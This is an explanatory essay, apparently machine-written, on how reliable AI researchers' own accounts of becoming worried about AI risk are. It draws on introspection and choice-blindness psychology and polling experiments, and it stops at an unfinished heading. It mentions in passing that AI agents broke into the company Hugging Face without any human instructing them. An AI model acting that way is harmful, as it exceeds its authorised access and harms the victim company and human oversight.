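# How reliable are AI researchers' own accounts of why they came to worry about AI risk?

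## What reasons do AI researchers give for becoming worried about AI?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which systems learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI), including chatbots such as ChatGPT, comes out of it. Since about 2019, and more visibly since 2023, a number of researchers who had ignored or dismissed the idea that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe have said they now take it seriously. Many have described in interviews, talks and blog posts what changed their minds.

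People who want to persuade other machine learning researchers to worry about AI will probably ask those who already worry what convinced them, then try the same arguments on the rest. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems and moved from Google to the AI company Anthropic in 2025, wrote *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) as "a message to my past self", setting out the best argument he could find that would have convinced him in 2019. Later that year he spoke on the subject in a keynote to language-model researchers, published as *Are large language models worth it?* (2025). Whether persuaders should copy this method depends on whether people know what changed their minds. If people are often wrong about this, persuaders will put their effort into arguments that didn't change those people's minds.

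A convert here is a researcher who moved from dismissing or ignoring catastrophic AI risk to taking it seriously. AI risk concern is the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or loss of human control, and that the risk is serious enough to act on now. A stated reason is what a person says changed their mind. It is usually easy to establish that someone gave a certain reason on a certain date, but much harder to find out whether that reason actually changed their mind.

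### Cause and justification

Suppose Anna hears from a friend she admires that a certain restaurant has a filthy kitchen. She believes it at once and stops eating there. A month later she comes across the city's inspection record, with its entries for mice and spoiled meat. Ask her a year on why she avoids the place and she will probably talk about the mice. The friend's remark was the cause of her belief, because it produced the belief. The inspection record is a justification: it supports the belief, and it would do so just as well if Anna had never read it. (Had she read the record first and believed it on that basis, one thing would have been both.)

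Anna's account of why she stopped eating at the restaurant is wrong, but the mice in its kitchen are still a good reason to eat elsewhere. Likewise, an argument about AI is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whatever led someone to accept it. Rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it is called the genetic fallacy. So a researcher's false account of why they became worried about AI doesn't make their argument any stronger or weaker.

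The cause of a change of mind does matter for persuasion. If Anna sends her brother the inspection record, she is using a method that nobody tried on her. It may work on him, but her own case is no evidence that it will. The cause also matters to outsiders who cannot judge the arguments and rely instead on how expert opinion is changing. They learn something about the evidence when an expert changes their mind because the evidence changed, but much less when the expert does so because their friends did.

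### Four kinds of stated reason

The reasons researchers give for becoming worried about AI fall roughly into four kinds: an argument, a capability of an AI system, another person, and a personal or emotional trigger.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who has won the Turing Award (the highest honour in computing), credits the argument of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about how people might keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. In an endorsement printed in the book, Pearl wrote that it "made me a convert" to Russell's concerns. The endorsement dates from the book's release in 2019, when TurnTrout, a blogger who had spent two summers at Russell's research centre, quoted it the day after opening his new copy. Pearl's next sentence, however, contrasts Russell, as a leading authority on AI, with "outside alarmists and futurists", so he is crediting Russell's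 authority as well as his reasoning. The endorsement may also leave out other things that moved Pearl, since its purpose was to recommend the book.

Carlini's worry depends on his view of what models can do. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), published four days before the message to his past self, he reviews his talks from roughly 2018 to 2021 and finds that he was plainly wrong. He had treated language models as toys for research. As late as 2021 he thought that a system trained only to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs and would not form any internal model of the world. Models then far exceeded any limit he might have set. This changed his mind about capability, but worry about harm needs a further step. He supplies it in the second post, where he argues that models will do cheaply, tirelessly and without scruple the work for which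 fraudsters, police states and employers must now pay people. He thinks human extinction is less likely than these harms and further off, though he does not rule it out. He also warns readers who doubt that models will get much better that nothing else he writes will convince them. If he is right about those readers, they would have to change their minds about capability before his argument about harm could persuade them.

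Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks (the layered, loosely brain-inspired programs behind modern AI), gave both a capability and an argument as reasons for his worry. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reports that he "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Hinton noted that GPT-4 has up to a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet by his estimate knows hundreds of times more than any one person. He inferred that its way of learning may be better than the brain's. He added that digital systems can pass copies of what they have learned to one another almost instantly, which people cannot do. He could hardly have made the observation about GPT-4 before it existed, but his point about copying doesn't depend on any particular model.

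Researchers less often publicly credit another person as the main reason for their worry. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a former Reed College student recalls arriving there in 2007 and meeting an admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The admirer convinced the student that creating AI would be the most important event in human history. Until then, the student had thought of AI as science fiction and had no settled view to give up. The story explains how the student came to care about AI, but only indirectly how they came to worry about it, since an important event need not be dangerous.

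Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, gives the clearest personal and emotional reasons. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that ChatGPT had shown him that progress was much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. He already knew some of the safety arguments from books and conversations, but he said he did not take them seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. He named the emotion as "love, not fear". Hieu Pham of OpenAI was much briefer. In February 2026 Axios quoted his post on X: "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." The word "finally" suggests that he had met the idea before, but "existential" could refer to human extinction or to a person's sense that their own work is losing its point. Pham would count as a convert only on the first reading.

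The table compares these accounts with two from September 2026 by people outside AI research. Borretti (2026) writes mostly as a software engineer in *The Education of a Doomer*. A longtime programmer gives his reasons in *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026). Bengio has two rows because he gave accounts two years apart, the earlier to TIME in August 2023.

| Who | Date of account | What the person says changed their mind | Kind of reason | Source |
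|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judea Pearl, computer scientist | 2019 | Russell's book, and Russell's standing as an authority | Argument; another person | Russell |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | May 2023 | GPT-4's breadth of knowledge; the ease with which digital systems share what they learn | Capability; argument | Hamilton |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | August 2023 | A "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, then months of adjustment | Capability; emotional prompt | TIME |
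| Yoshua Bengio | 2025 | ChatGPT; arguments he already knew; thoughts of his children and grandchild | Capability; argument; personal prompt | Bengio |
| Nicholas Carlini, then between Google and Anthropic | March 2025 | Models did what he had thought they could not | Capability | Carlini |
| Hieu Pham, OpenAI | February 2026 | He "finally" felt the threat | Emotional prompt | Axios |
| Former Reed College student | Undated; recalls 2007 | A fellow student's enthusiasm | Another person | *Diary of a Doomer* |
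| Borretti, writer on software (not an AI researcher) | September 2026 | Political arguments; newer models that misbehave more | Argument; capability | Borretti |
| Long-time programmer (not an AI researcher) | September 2026 | AI agents' break-in at the company Hugging Face; coding models he used; another person's blog post | Capability; another person | *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* |

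Six of the nine rows contain more than one kind of reason, and some of the sorting is debatable. A blog post that changed a reader's mind could go under argument or under another person. The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, counts as a capability because it showed what OpenAI's agents could do, but people were also alarmed that no human had told the agents to do it. Counting the rows doesn't show which kind of reason works best, because the table includes only people who changed their minds and chose to write or talk about it. It leaves out researchers who read *Human Compatible* and were unconvinced, and there may be a great many of them.

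Some accounts distinguish between holding a view about AI risk and feeling alarmed by it, which the table does not. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, posted on a forum for the effective altruism movement, a reader describes finding a well-known 2022 list of arguments for AI doom convincing but doing little about it, because the danger did not feel real until the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin's *Rethinking AI* is close to the reverse case. She withdrew an earlier post explaining why she was no "AI doomer", because models had become able to do things she had not expected, but said that emotionally she was still not worried. If people's views and feelings about AI risk can differ in this way, then "what changed your mind?" may be two questions, and someone who became worried may answer whichever is easier.

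Noah Smith, an economics commentator, gave both sorts of answer in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), after readers asked why his writing on AI had turned gloomy. He first replied that he had been in a bad mood because his pet rabbit was sick. He treated the mood as explaining only the tone of a single post, and gave a longer, reasoned account of why he feared catastrophe more than he had three years earlier. That division may be correct, but almost anyone would prefer to make it, and Smith was unusual mainly in mentioning his mood.

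Borretti describes his growing belief that people will hand control over to AI systems as a "slow, gradual accumulation of tiny little grains of evidence", with no moment of insight. Someone whose view changed this way has no single cause to report, though readers and interviewers nearly always ask for one.

### Four rival explanations

When someone says an argument made them worry about AI, the simplest explanation is that it did. If so, it would make sense for anyone trying to persuade others to pass that argument on. We would also expect people to change their minds fairly soon after first understanding the argument. Bengio and the forum writer had both known the arguments for some time before their views changed, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

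Researchers might instead have become worried because of a capability shock, a sudden, visible advance in what AI systems can do that upsets earlier expectations, as ChatGPT did for Bengio. If so, many researchers should become worried at about the same time, whatever they have read, and demonstrating a system should persuade them better than sending an essay. Arguments may still have played a part. A typical argument for AI risk has two premises, that machines will soon outdo people at most tasks and that nobody knows how to keep such machines under control. A researcher can accept the second premise for years without worrying because the first seems absurd. When a new model makes the first seem plausible, the researcher suddenly accepts the conclusion. The researcher may then truthfully give either the argument or the model as the reason, but leave out part of the cause.

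Researchers may also have become worried because of who voiced the concern, such as a friend, supervisor or rival. Psychologists call this a messenger effect. If it played a part, changes of view would tend to follow acquaintance and prestige. Bengio has denied this in his own case, telling TIME that he and Hinton came to much the same conclusion "without talking to each other". Few scientists would enjoy admitting to such influence, so the scarcity of admissions in public accounts is weak evidence that it is rare.

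The last possibility is that the belief came before the reasons. Someone gradually becomes worried because of mood, temperament or a change of job, looks for considerations that support the worry, and later remembers them as what persuaded them. Finding reasons this way is usually called post-hoc rationalization. Carlini suspects that people mostly do this, at least when they think about the future of AI, and he gives this as his reason for avoiding deeply technical arguments in that post.

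In September 2026 Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, claimed that the people closest to the technology tend to grow more concerned as they become more senior, according to *How AI 'Could kill us all'* in Tom's Guide. If he is right, senior staff may have had more time to think about the arguments, or they may see new systems before anyone else does. They also spend their days among worried colleagues, who may influence them, and people already inclined to worry may be more likely to join a company like Anthropic and stay long enough to become senior. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person, which makes the public record hard to interpret.

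## Can people tell what caused their own judgements?

Asking the researchers themselves can help us choose among these explanations only if people can tell what caused their own judgements, and psychologists have disagreed about this for almost fifty years. The experiments described here deal with small judgements, such as which stockings are better made, and none concerns AI. But in an experiment the psychologist controls some of what influences a person, and can therefore check the person's explanation in a way that is impossible in an interview with a researcher who came to worry about AI risk.

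### The case against self-knowledge

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people know what they think, feel, attend to and intend, but have little or no access to the process that led them to think it. For example, if you ask a man for his mother's maiden name, he can tell you at once, but if you ask how he remembered it, he can only say that it came to him.

People answer much more readily when asked why they took a job or like a friend. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson thought that such answers come from general theories about what causes what. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply have considered why people usually enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most disliked weren't there. He may well be right, but anyone who shared his theory and had seen the guest list could have given the same explanation,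 so his being right doesn't show that he observed his own mental processes.

Sometimes a person's theory about what caused their judgement is false, but they believe it. Psychologists call this confabulation. It differs from lying because the person doesn't intend to deceive. Post-hoc rationalization becomes confabulation when people mistake reasons they found later for the ones that first persuaded them.

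Nisbett and Wilson's best-known evidence comes from a study presented as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence shoppers through the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers may hold off from choosing the first things they see in favour of later ones.

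In another experiment, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which the experimenters had chosen to prompt particular answers later. A student who had learned "ocean–moon" should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the word pairs doubled the share of expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these students had recognised a real influence, because the number claiming one bore little relation to the number the pairs had probably influenced. For some answers nobody claimed an influence,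 and for one answer more than twice as many students claimed it as had probably been influenced.

The students' explanations may have been better than this suggests. If 10% of students give the expected answer without seeing the word pairs, then about half of those who gave it after seeing them would have done so anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may fully explain their answers. It may still partly explain the rest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that the word pairs may have been necessary for some answers without being sufficient, so a student who named something else may have named the more important cause.

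A third experiment is more relevant to whether a colleague's standing can change someone's mind. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for the man had affected their view of his accent. Those who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less. A researcher who finds an argument more convincing because someone they admire is making it could make the same mistake, and say they admire the person because the argument is good. Pearl praised both Russell's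 reasoning and his authority in a few lines, and he may not know how much each influenced him.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran a more elaborate test, in which women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, then said how much each factor had affected each judgement. Other women, the observers, guessed what effect such facts would have without seeing a file.

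On intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. The observers did just as well, at 0.98. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports had almost no relation to the real effects, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same theories, which were good for intelligence and poor for the rest. They proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. An outsider could guess that a new AI system had alarmed an AI researcher, so by this standard a researcher who correctly says so hasn't shown any special access to their own mind.

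They accepted that people are sometimes right. If a stranger walks up and hits you, for example, you will know why you dislike him. They also warned that they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions of what would influence people turned out to be no more accurate than people's reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

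### Defending a choice one did not make

People sometimes give reasons for choices they never made. In their first experiment on this, published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but in three of the fifteen rounds used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. According to a summary in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time, and 70% remained unnoticed after the experiment had ended. The researchers call this effect choice blindness. Some participants justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been why they chose the other. Others mentioned features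 missing from the photograph in their hand, and they may have been remembering their real reason.

Because people might care less about strangers' faces than about right and wrong, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the trick on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements on issues then being debated in Sweden. The experimenters had lightly glued a slip carrying some of the statements over the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck there, exposing reversed versions of the same statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale state monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

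The experimenters then asked each participant to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many gave coherent arguments for it. Participants corrected a little under half of the reversed answers, usually by saying they must have misread the question. Those with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals that turned a rating at one end of the scale into its opposite. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

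A later experiment in the same style tested political opinions, but only part of its result was replicated elsewhere. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered the answers of 113 voters on campaign issues such as income tax. The voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers that they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposite political camp. Many then moved their voting intention towards that camp. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried something similar in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration, so some trace of the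 original opinion seems to have survived.

Choice blindness studies show that people can produce sensible, sincere reasons within seconds for a view that is not theirs, so we shouldn't put much weight on how fluent or well argued a convert's account is. The studies don't show that people are wrong about the choices they really made. Most converts are also in a different position from someone given a doctored questionnaire, since a researcher who had mocked AI risk for years would surely notice a form on which they appeared to have always feared it.

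### Two objections

Nisbett and Wilson had critics almost at once. In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, published in 1978 in the same journal as the original article, the psychologists Smith and Miller objected that the claim was impossible to falsify. If someone gives a wrong explanation, Nisbett and Wilson can say that the person lacks access to the cause, and if someone gives a right one, they can say that the person had a lucky theory. The objection is only partly fair, because Nisbett and Wilson did say that it would count against them if people could explain their own judgements better than outsiders could.

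Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had defined causes in a way that meant participants could not know them. In the stockings study, for example, the effect of position appears only when someone compares the choices of many shoppers. A shopper who chooses once has nothing to compare, so perhaps we should not expect her to notice the effect. A researcher who became worried once has nothing to compare either. To learn whether the worry would have come without a particular book, we would need to see what happened to similar people who hadn't read it.

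The remaining criticism, from Smith and Miller, was that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that people did have access to their own mental processes. The original analysis was also weak because, for each of the four judgements, it compared only five average reports with five average effects, and a correlation from five pairs is extremely imprecise. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.14 from five pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9. So these figures cannot establish Nisbett and Wilson's claim that the readers' accuracy on liking, sympathy and flexibility was nil. Some individual readers may also have known quite well what had swayed them, which the averages would hide.

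Much later, *Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, December 2025) argued that the sceptical reading of the stocking experiment rests on two confusions. The first is about what introspection is supposed to tell us. Sceptics test whether people know the psychological causes of a process of deciding, when they should test whether people know the process itself. A shopper might be right that she compared the four pairs and came to think the last one the best made, yet have no idea why it struck her that way. The second confusion is to treat reasoning about oneself, or looking back on what one did, as introspection. Someone asked afterwards why she chose a pair may well be doing one of these, so her mistake would tell us little about introspection.

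This may be a good defence of introspection, but it does little for anyone who wants to use converts' accounts to persuade others. Persuaders want to know what caused the conversion, and the article's defence depends on the claim that introspection is the wrong way to find causes. They also rely on the kind of looking back that the article distinguishes from introspection. If the article is right, converts can describe their own deliberation very accurately and still be wrong about what made one consideration feel weightier than it had a year before.

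### Knowing how one chooses a home

Smith and Miller had recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have access to their mental processes, instead of whether they have it. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested one set of conditions in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, using five studies with 1,144 people in all. In the first two, each participant made 100 choices between two imaginary homes to rent, which a table described by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third study used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen, which gave them some reason to choose carefully.

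Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and what method they had used, such as choosing by one attribute alone or counting every attribute they cared about equally. Morris and colleagues fitted mathematical models to the 100 choices to find the weights and method that best accounted for them, then compared these with the participants' reports. Only 40% of participants weighed up all the attributes in the textbook way, though earlier researchers had assumed that everyone does. Studies that relied on this assumption had probably misjudged how much people know about their choices.

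The first row of the table gives the average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights in the model. The second row leaves out participants who decided on a single attribute, because they only had to name it to get a perfect score. The third row gives the share who described their whole method correctly. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
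|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reported and modelled weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Described the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These results are much better than Nisbett and Wilson's, but they do not show that the participants looked inward. Participants might have worked out their preferences from their own choices, as a stranger could. Morris and colleagues therefore ran two more studies, in which each new participant saw all of one earlier participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and method. These observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, even though only the observers could earn a bonus for accuracy. Their average correlation on weights was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, the original participants'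 advantage over observers counts as awareness.

Morris and colleagues were more cautious, saying that they think introspection is the most likely explanation for people's accuracy but have not ruled out others. People may instead infer how much weight they give each factor from things they know about themselves that a stranger doesn't, such as that they have always hated small rooms, without observing how they chose. If so, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have reported their choices more accurately, and observers who resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background should also have done better, but neither group did.

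Before publishing, they had also asked 147 decision scientists, who study judgement and choice, to predict the results for homes. The average prediction for the correlation on weights was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average of 0.32. The experts' average prediction for method, 36%, was almost exactly right. So the specialists greatly underestimated how well people know what they value in a home. We should be wary of dismissing converts' accounts merely because psychologists are known to distrust introspection.

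People's accuracy varied from almost perfect to worse than chance, and nothing that Morris and colleagues measured explained much of the variation. People who scored high on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight were no more accurate than others. So AI researchers who seem unusually thoughtful about their own minds may be no more reliable about why they came to worry about AI risk than those who don't.

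More importantly, the participants only had to say how much they cared about things listed in the table. The studies did not test whether people notice influences that nobody has listed, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Morris and colleagues suggest testing this by adding subtle visual cues to the task and checking whether people can report their effect. They add that people may have more difficulty with social choices, because they may not want to know, or to reveal, what swayed them. So people may know which qualities of a home they value and still fail to notice that a friend's enthusiasm made them value one of those qualities more.

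### Does a change of worldview meet the conditions?

These studies suggest that people report the causes of a judgement most accurately when they made it recently and deliberately, they have made many like it, and the possible influences on it were few and easy to see. A change of mind about AI risk usually takes months, and it meets few of these conditions.

Nisbett and Wilson thought delay was perhaps the main source of error. Their participants had usually given their explanations within minutes, often seconds. After a longer gap, a person may forget something that influenced them and remember influences that were never there, so their explanation becomes more like the standard one. People can also misremember their own earlier opinions. The former Reed College student was describing events of 2007. Carlini did better by going back to the talks he had given, which are good evidence of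 what he thought at the time but not of what later changed his mind.

Someone who chooses between a hundred pairs of homes can notice that they always pick the larger one, but a researcher has only one change of mind about AI to look back on. New models, new papers, conversations at work, and perhaps a new job or a new child all came within the same few months, and most of these are plausible causes. According to Nisbett and Wilson, the accuracy of such accounts depends on there being few plausible causes that had no effect, and here there may be a dozen.

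Converts can come closest to meeting the condition of deliberateness, because some of them did reason step by step. A researcher who had long resisted an argument because of a single premise can probably say which premise it was, which is fairly close to reporting which attribute of a home decided the matter. Hinton's comparison of GPT-4 with the brain is reasoning of this kind. Borretti instead describes tiny grains of evidence, and nobody could be expected to say how much each one mattered.

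Nisbett and Wilson noted that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can describe their own judgements fairly well, and explained this by their training, which teaches them how much weight to give each kind of evidence. People who know the rules and follow them can report accurately just by reciting the rules. Scientists are also taught a rule, that they should change their minds because of evidence and argument. A researcher who followed this rule will say that evidence and argument changed their mind. One who was mostly following admired colleagues will say the same, not necessarily dishonestly, because the profession teaches everyone to expect that explanation. The explanation therefore does little to tell the two researchers apart.

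An unexpected reason is a little more informative. Few outsiders would have guessed that Bengio would mention his grandchild, so he was probably drawing on something only he knew. But he may have known only that he had the thought and that it moved him. People can usually report such things, and there is no special reason to doubt him. However, he could not have observed whether he would have kept setting the safety arguments aside without that thought.

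## Do people answer correctly when asked whether something changed their mind?

Voters are in the same position as Bengio when pollsters ask them whether a scandal changed their view of a politician. Because pollsters question thousands of people at a time, political scientists have been able to check the answers against experiments. They have done this with American voters but, so far, not with AI researchers.

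### What the question asks for

Suppose a voter reads that a politician has taken bribes. Statisticians write Y(1) for her attitude toward the politician if she knows about the bribes, and Y(0) for her attitude if she doesn't. The effect of the news on her is Y(1) − Y(0). If she would rate the politician 5 out of 7 without the news and 3 with it, the effect is −2. But she either knows about the bribes or she doesn't, so researchers can observe only one of the two ratings, and someone has to guess the other.

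Some guesses about what would have happened otherwise are safe. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) gives the example of a skydiver who lands alive with a parachute. We can be confident that he would have died without it, because we know what happens to people who fall from planes. We know much less about what a person's opinion would have been under different circumstances.

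A change question asks directly whether something changed the respondent's view, for instance whether the bribes made her more or less likely to vote for the politician. To answer, she has to compare what she thinks with what she would otherwise have thought. She reports only the direction of the difference (more, less or no change), so a voter who wavered slightly gives the same answer as one who switched sides. Graham and Coppock's research assistant found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018.

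One poll asked Alabama voters about Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate whom several women had accused of sexual misconduct toward them when they were underage. Twenty-nine percent said the allegations made them more likely to support him. Many commentators took this literally and were appalled. Others thought these voters meant only that they supported Moore anyway.

### Answering a different question

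People sometimes use a question to express an attitude it didn't ask about, which the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker call response substitution. A diner who liked a restaurant's food but hated the service may say the food was terrible when asked about it. According to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of the business school where Gal and Rucker worked, she sees the question as a chance "to express her negative attitude toward the restaurant". Someone who does this when asked whether something changed her mind reports how strongly she holds her view instead of how much it changed. Supporters will then tend to say that any news made them more supportive, and opponents that it made them less so.

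Response substitution is different from confabulation. A confabulating shopper has a false belief about why she chose a pair of stockings, whereas a Moore supporter who said "more likely" may have known that the allegations hadn't changed his support and picked the only answer that sounded loyal. If so, a better question might get an accurate answer from him.

It also implies, testably, that people who have already had the chance to say where they stand should feel less need to say it again when asked about change. Graham and Coppock cite an experiment in which party loyalty skewed people's ratings of how attractive potential dates were. The skew shrank substantially when people could also rate the dates' moral values.

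### The accusation against Tony Cornish

To find out how inaccurate answers to change questions can be, Graham and Coppock needed news their respondents hadn't heard. They chose an accusation against Tony Cornish, a Republican in the Minnesota legislature whom few people outside his district knew. A Democratic colleague said he had made inappropriate sexual comments, which he denied.

One randomly assigned group read a short biography of Cornish that included the accusation, then answered a change question about supporting him against a moderate Democrat. Another group did the same, but first rated their support for him on a seven-point scale.

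The remaining respondents were randomly assigned to read the biography with or without the accusation, and then rated their support for Cornish on the same scale. Because assignment was random, the difference between the two groups' average ratings is an unbiased estimate of the accusation's average effect. Respondents then answered a counterfactual question by imagining they had read the other version and rating Cornish again. The difference between a person's two ratings is that person's own estimate of the effect.

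| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Change question: "less likely" to support him | 87% | 24% |
| Change question: "no change" | 11% | 57% |
| Change question: "more likely" | 2% | 19% |
| "Less likely", among those who first rated their support | 63% | 38% |
| Effect according to the counterfactual question (scale points) | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Effect according to the experiment (scale points) | 0.02 | −2.01 |

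The percentages follow *Errata*, a note of corrections on Coppock's website, because the article's appendix had swapped the headings for "less" and "no change".

Answers to the change question suggested that the accusation had reduced Democrats' support for Cornish but had little effect on most Republicans. But in the experiment, Democrats rated him about the same whether or not they had read the accusation, presumably because few of them would have voted for him over a moderate Democrat anyway. Republicans rated him two points lower after reading it, the difference between "slightly likely" and "slightly unlikely" to support him. The counterfactual question got the general pattern right, but it overstated the effect on Democrats by half a point and understated the effect on Republicans by almost a full point.

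Only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the change question without rating Cornish first. The experiment's estimate for Democrats has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so their support may have dropped by half a point, as they guessed. It is much less likely that 87% of them dropped by a full point or more, since that would have lowered their average by almost 0.9 points unless others moved the opposite way. Many may have moved by less than a point, which a seven-point scale could easily miss.

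### Twelve wrong signs out of twenty

Graham and Coppock made the same comparison for ten pieces of information, including the contents of a tax law and murder rates in states with and without the death penalty. Counting Democrats and Republicans separately gave them 20 comparisons. The change question pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of them, and the counterfactual question in 3. They wrote that in all three, neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero, but *Errata* corrects this to two, with the effect of the Cornish accusation on Democrats as the exception.

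The change question did no better than a coin, which would have been wrong about 10 times out of 20. This is less bad than it sounds, because several of the real effects were close to zero, and the sign of an experiment's estimate is then partly luck. The more serious problem is that answers to change questions can suggest a large change where there was hardly any. After reading about the 2017 tax law, 70% of Republicans said the information made them more supportive of it and none said less, while 58% of Democrats said it made them less supportive. In the experiment, the information had small effects on both parties, neither distinguishable from zero.

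The counterfactual question's score is somewhat flattering, because people's first ratings count towards both its estimate and the experiment's. If equal numbers of people read each version, the counterfactual estimate works out as

½ [Y(1) − Y(0)] + ½ [G(1) − G(0)]

where the Ys are average first ratings and the Gs are average guesses about how one would have rated the other version. The first half of the formula contains the experiment's own estimate, so the two are bound to agree to some extent. Graham and Coppock acknowledge that the estimates are not independent. They also ran a stricter test, comparing people's guesses with the ratings of those who really had read the other version. The two differed by more than chance would explain in 12 of 40 comparisons. With samples this small, some of the other 28 guesses were probably wrong as well.

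The test for response substitution came out roughly as expected. The share of people who reported any change was 10 percentage points lower when they had first rated their support or belief. *Errata* puts the drop at 13.5 points for Democrats, 7.9 for Republicans and 2.2 for independents, though the last figure is very imprecise.

### Voters who had no side

The counterfactual question may show less change only because its scales are too coarse to pick up small shifts. Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2025) checked this with a scale from 0 to 100 in *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?* In June 2023, shortly after a federal indictment accused Donald Trump of mishandling classified documents, they asked half of 5,011 Americans a change question and the other half a counterfactual question.

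Among people planning to vote in the Republican primary, 43% said that the indictment made them more likely to vote for Trump, and 16% said less likely. In the counterfactual version, they gave themselves on average a 64.1% chance of voting for him, and guessed that it would have been 65.7% if they hadn't known about the indictment. The indictment therefore appeared to have helped Trump with these voters when they were asked the change question, but to have hurt him slightly when they were asked the counterfactual one. Even when Barari and colleagues counted a one-point difference between the two chances as a change, only 13% reported becoming more likely to vote for him.

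People who didn't plan to vote in either primary answered the two questions much more similarly. When asked whether the indictment had affected their belief that Trump mishandled the documents, 47% reported no change on the change question and 50% on the counterfactual one. Barari and colleagues suspect that this agreement is partly an accident. Someone with a lukewarm opinion who mistakenly reports the opinion instead of the change will give a lukewarm answer. That answer is about right if the opinion barely moved, so response substitution distorts answers most when people feel strongly.

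These answers could not be compared with an experiment, because over 90% of Americans had already heard about the indictment. The same problem applies to researchers who came to worry about AI risk, since nobody can find out how they would react to ChatGPT if they were only now learning of it.

### Trump's conviction

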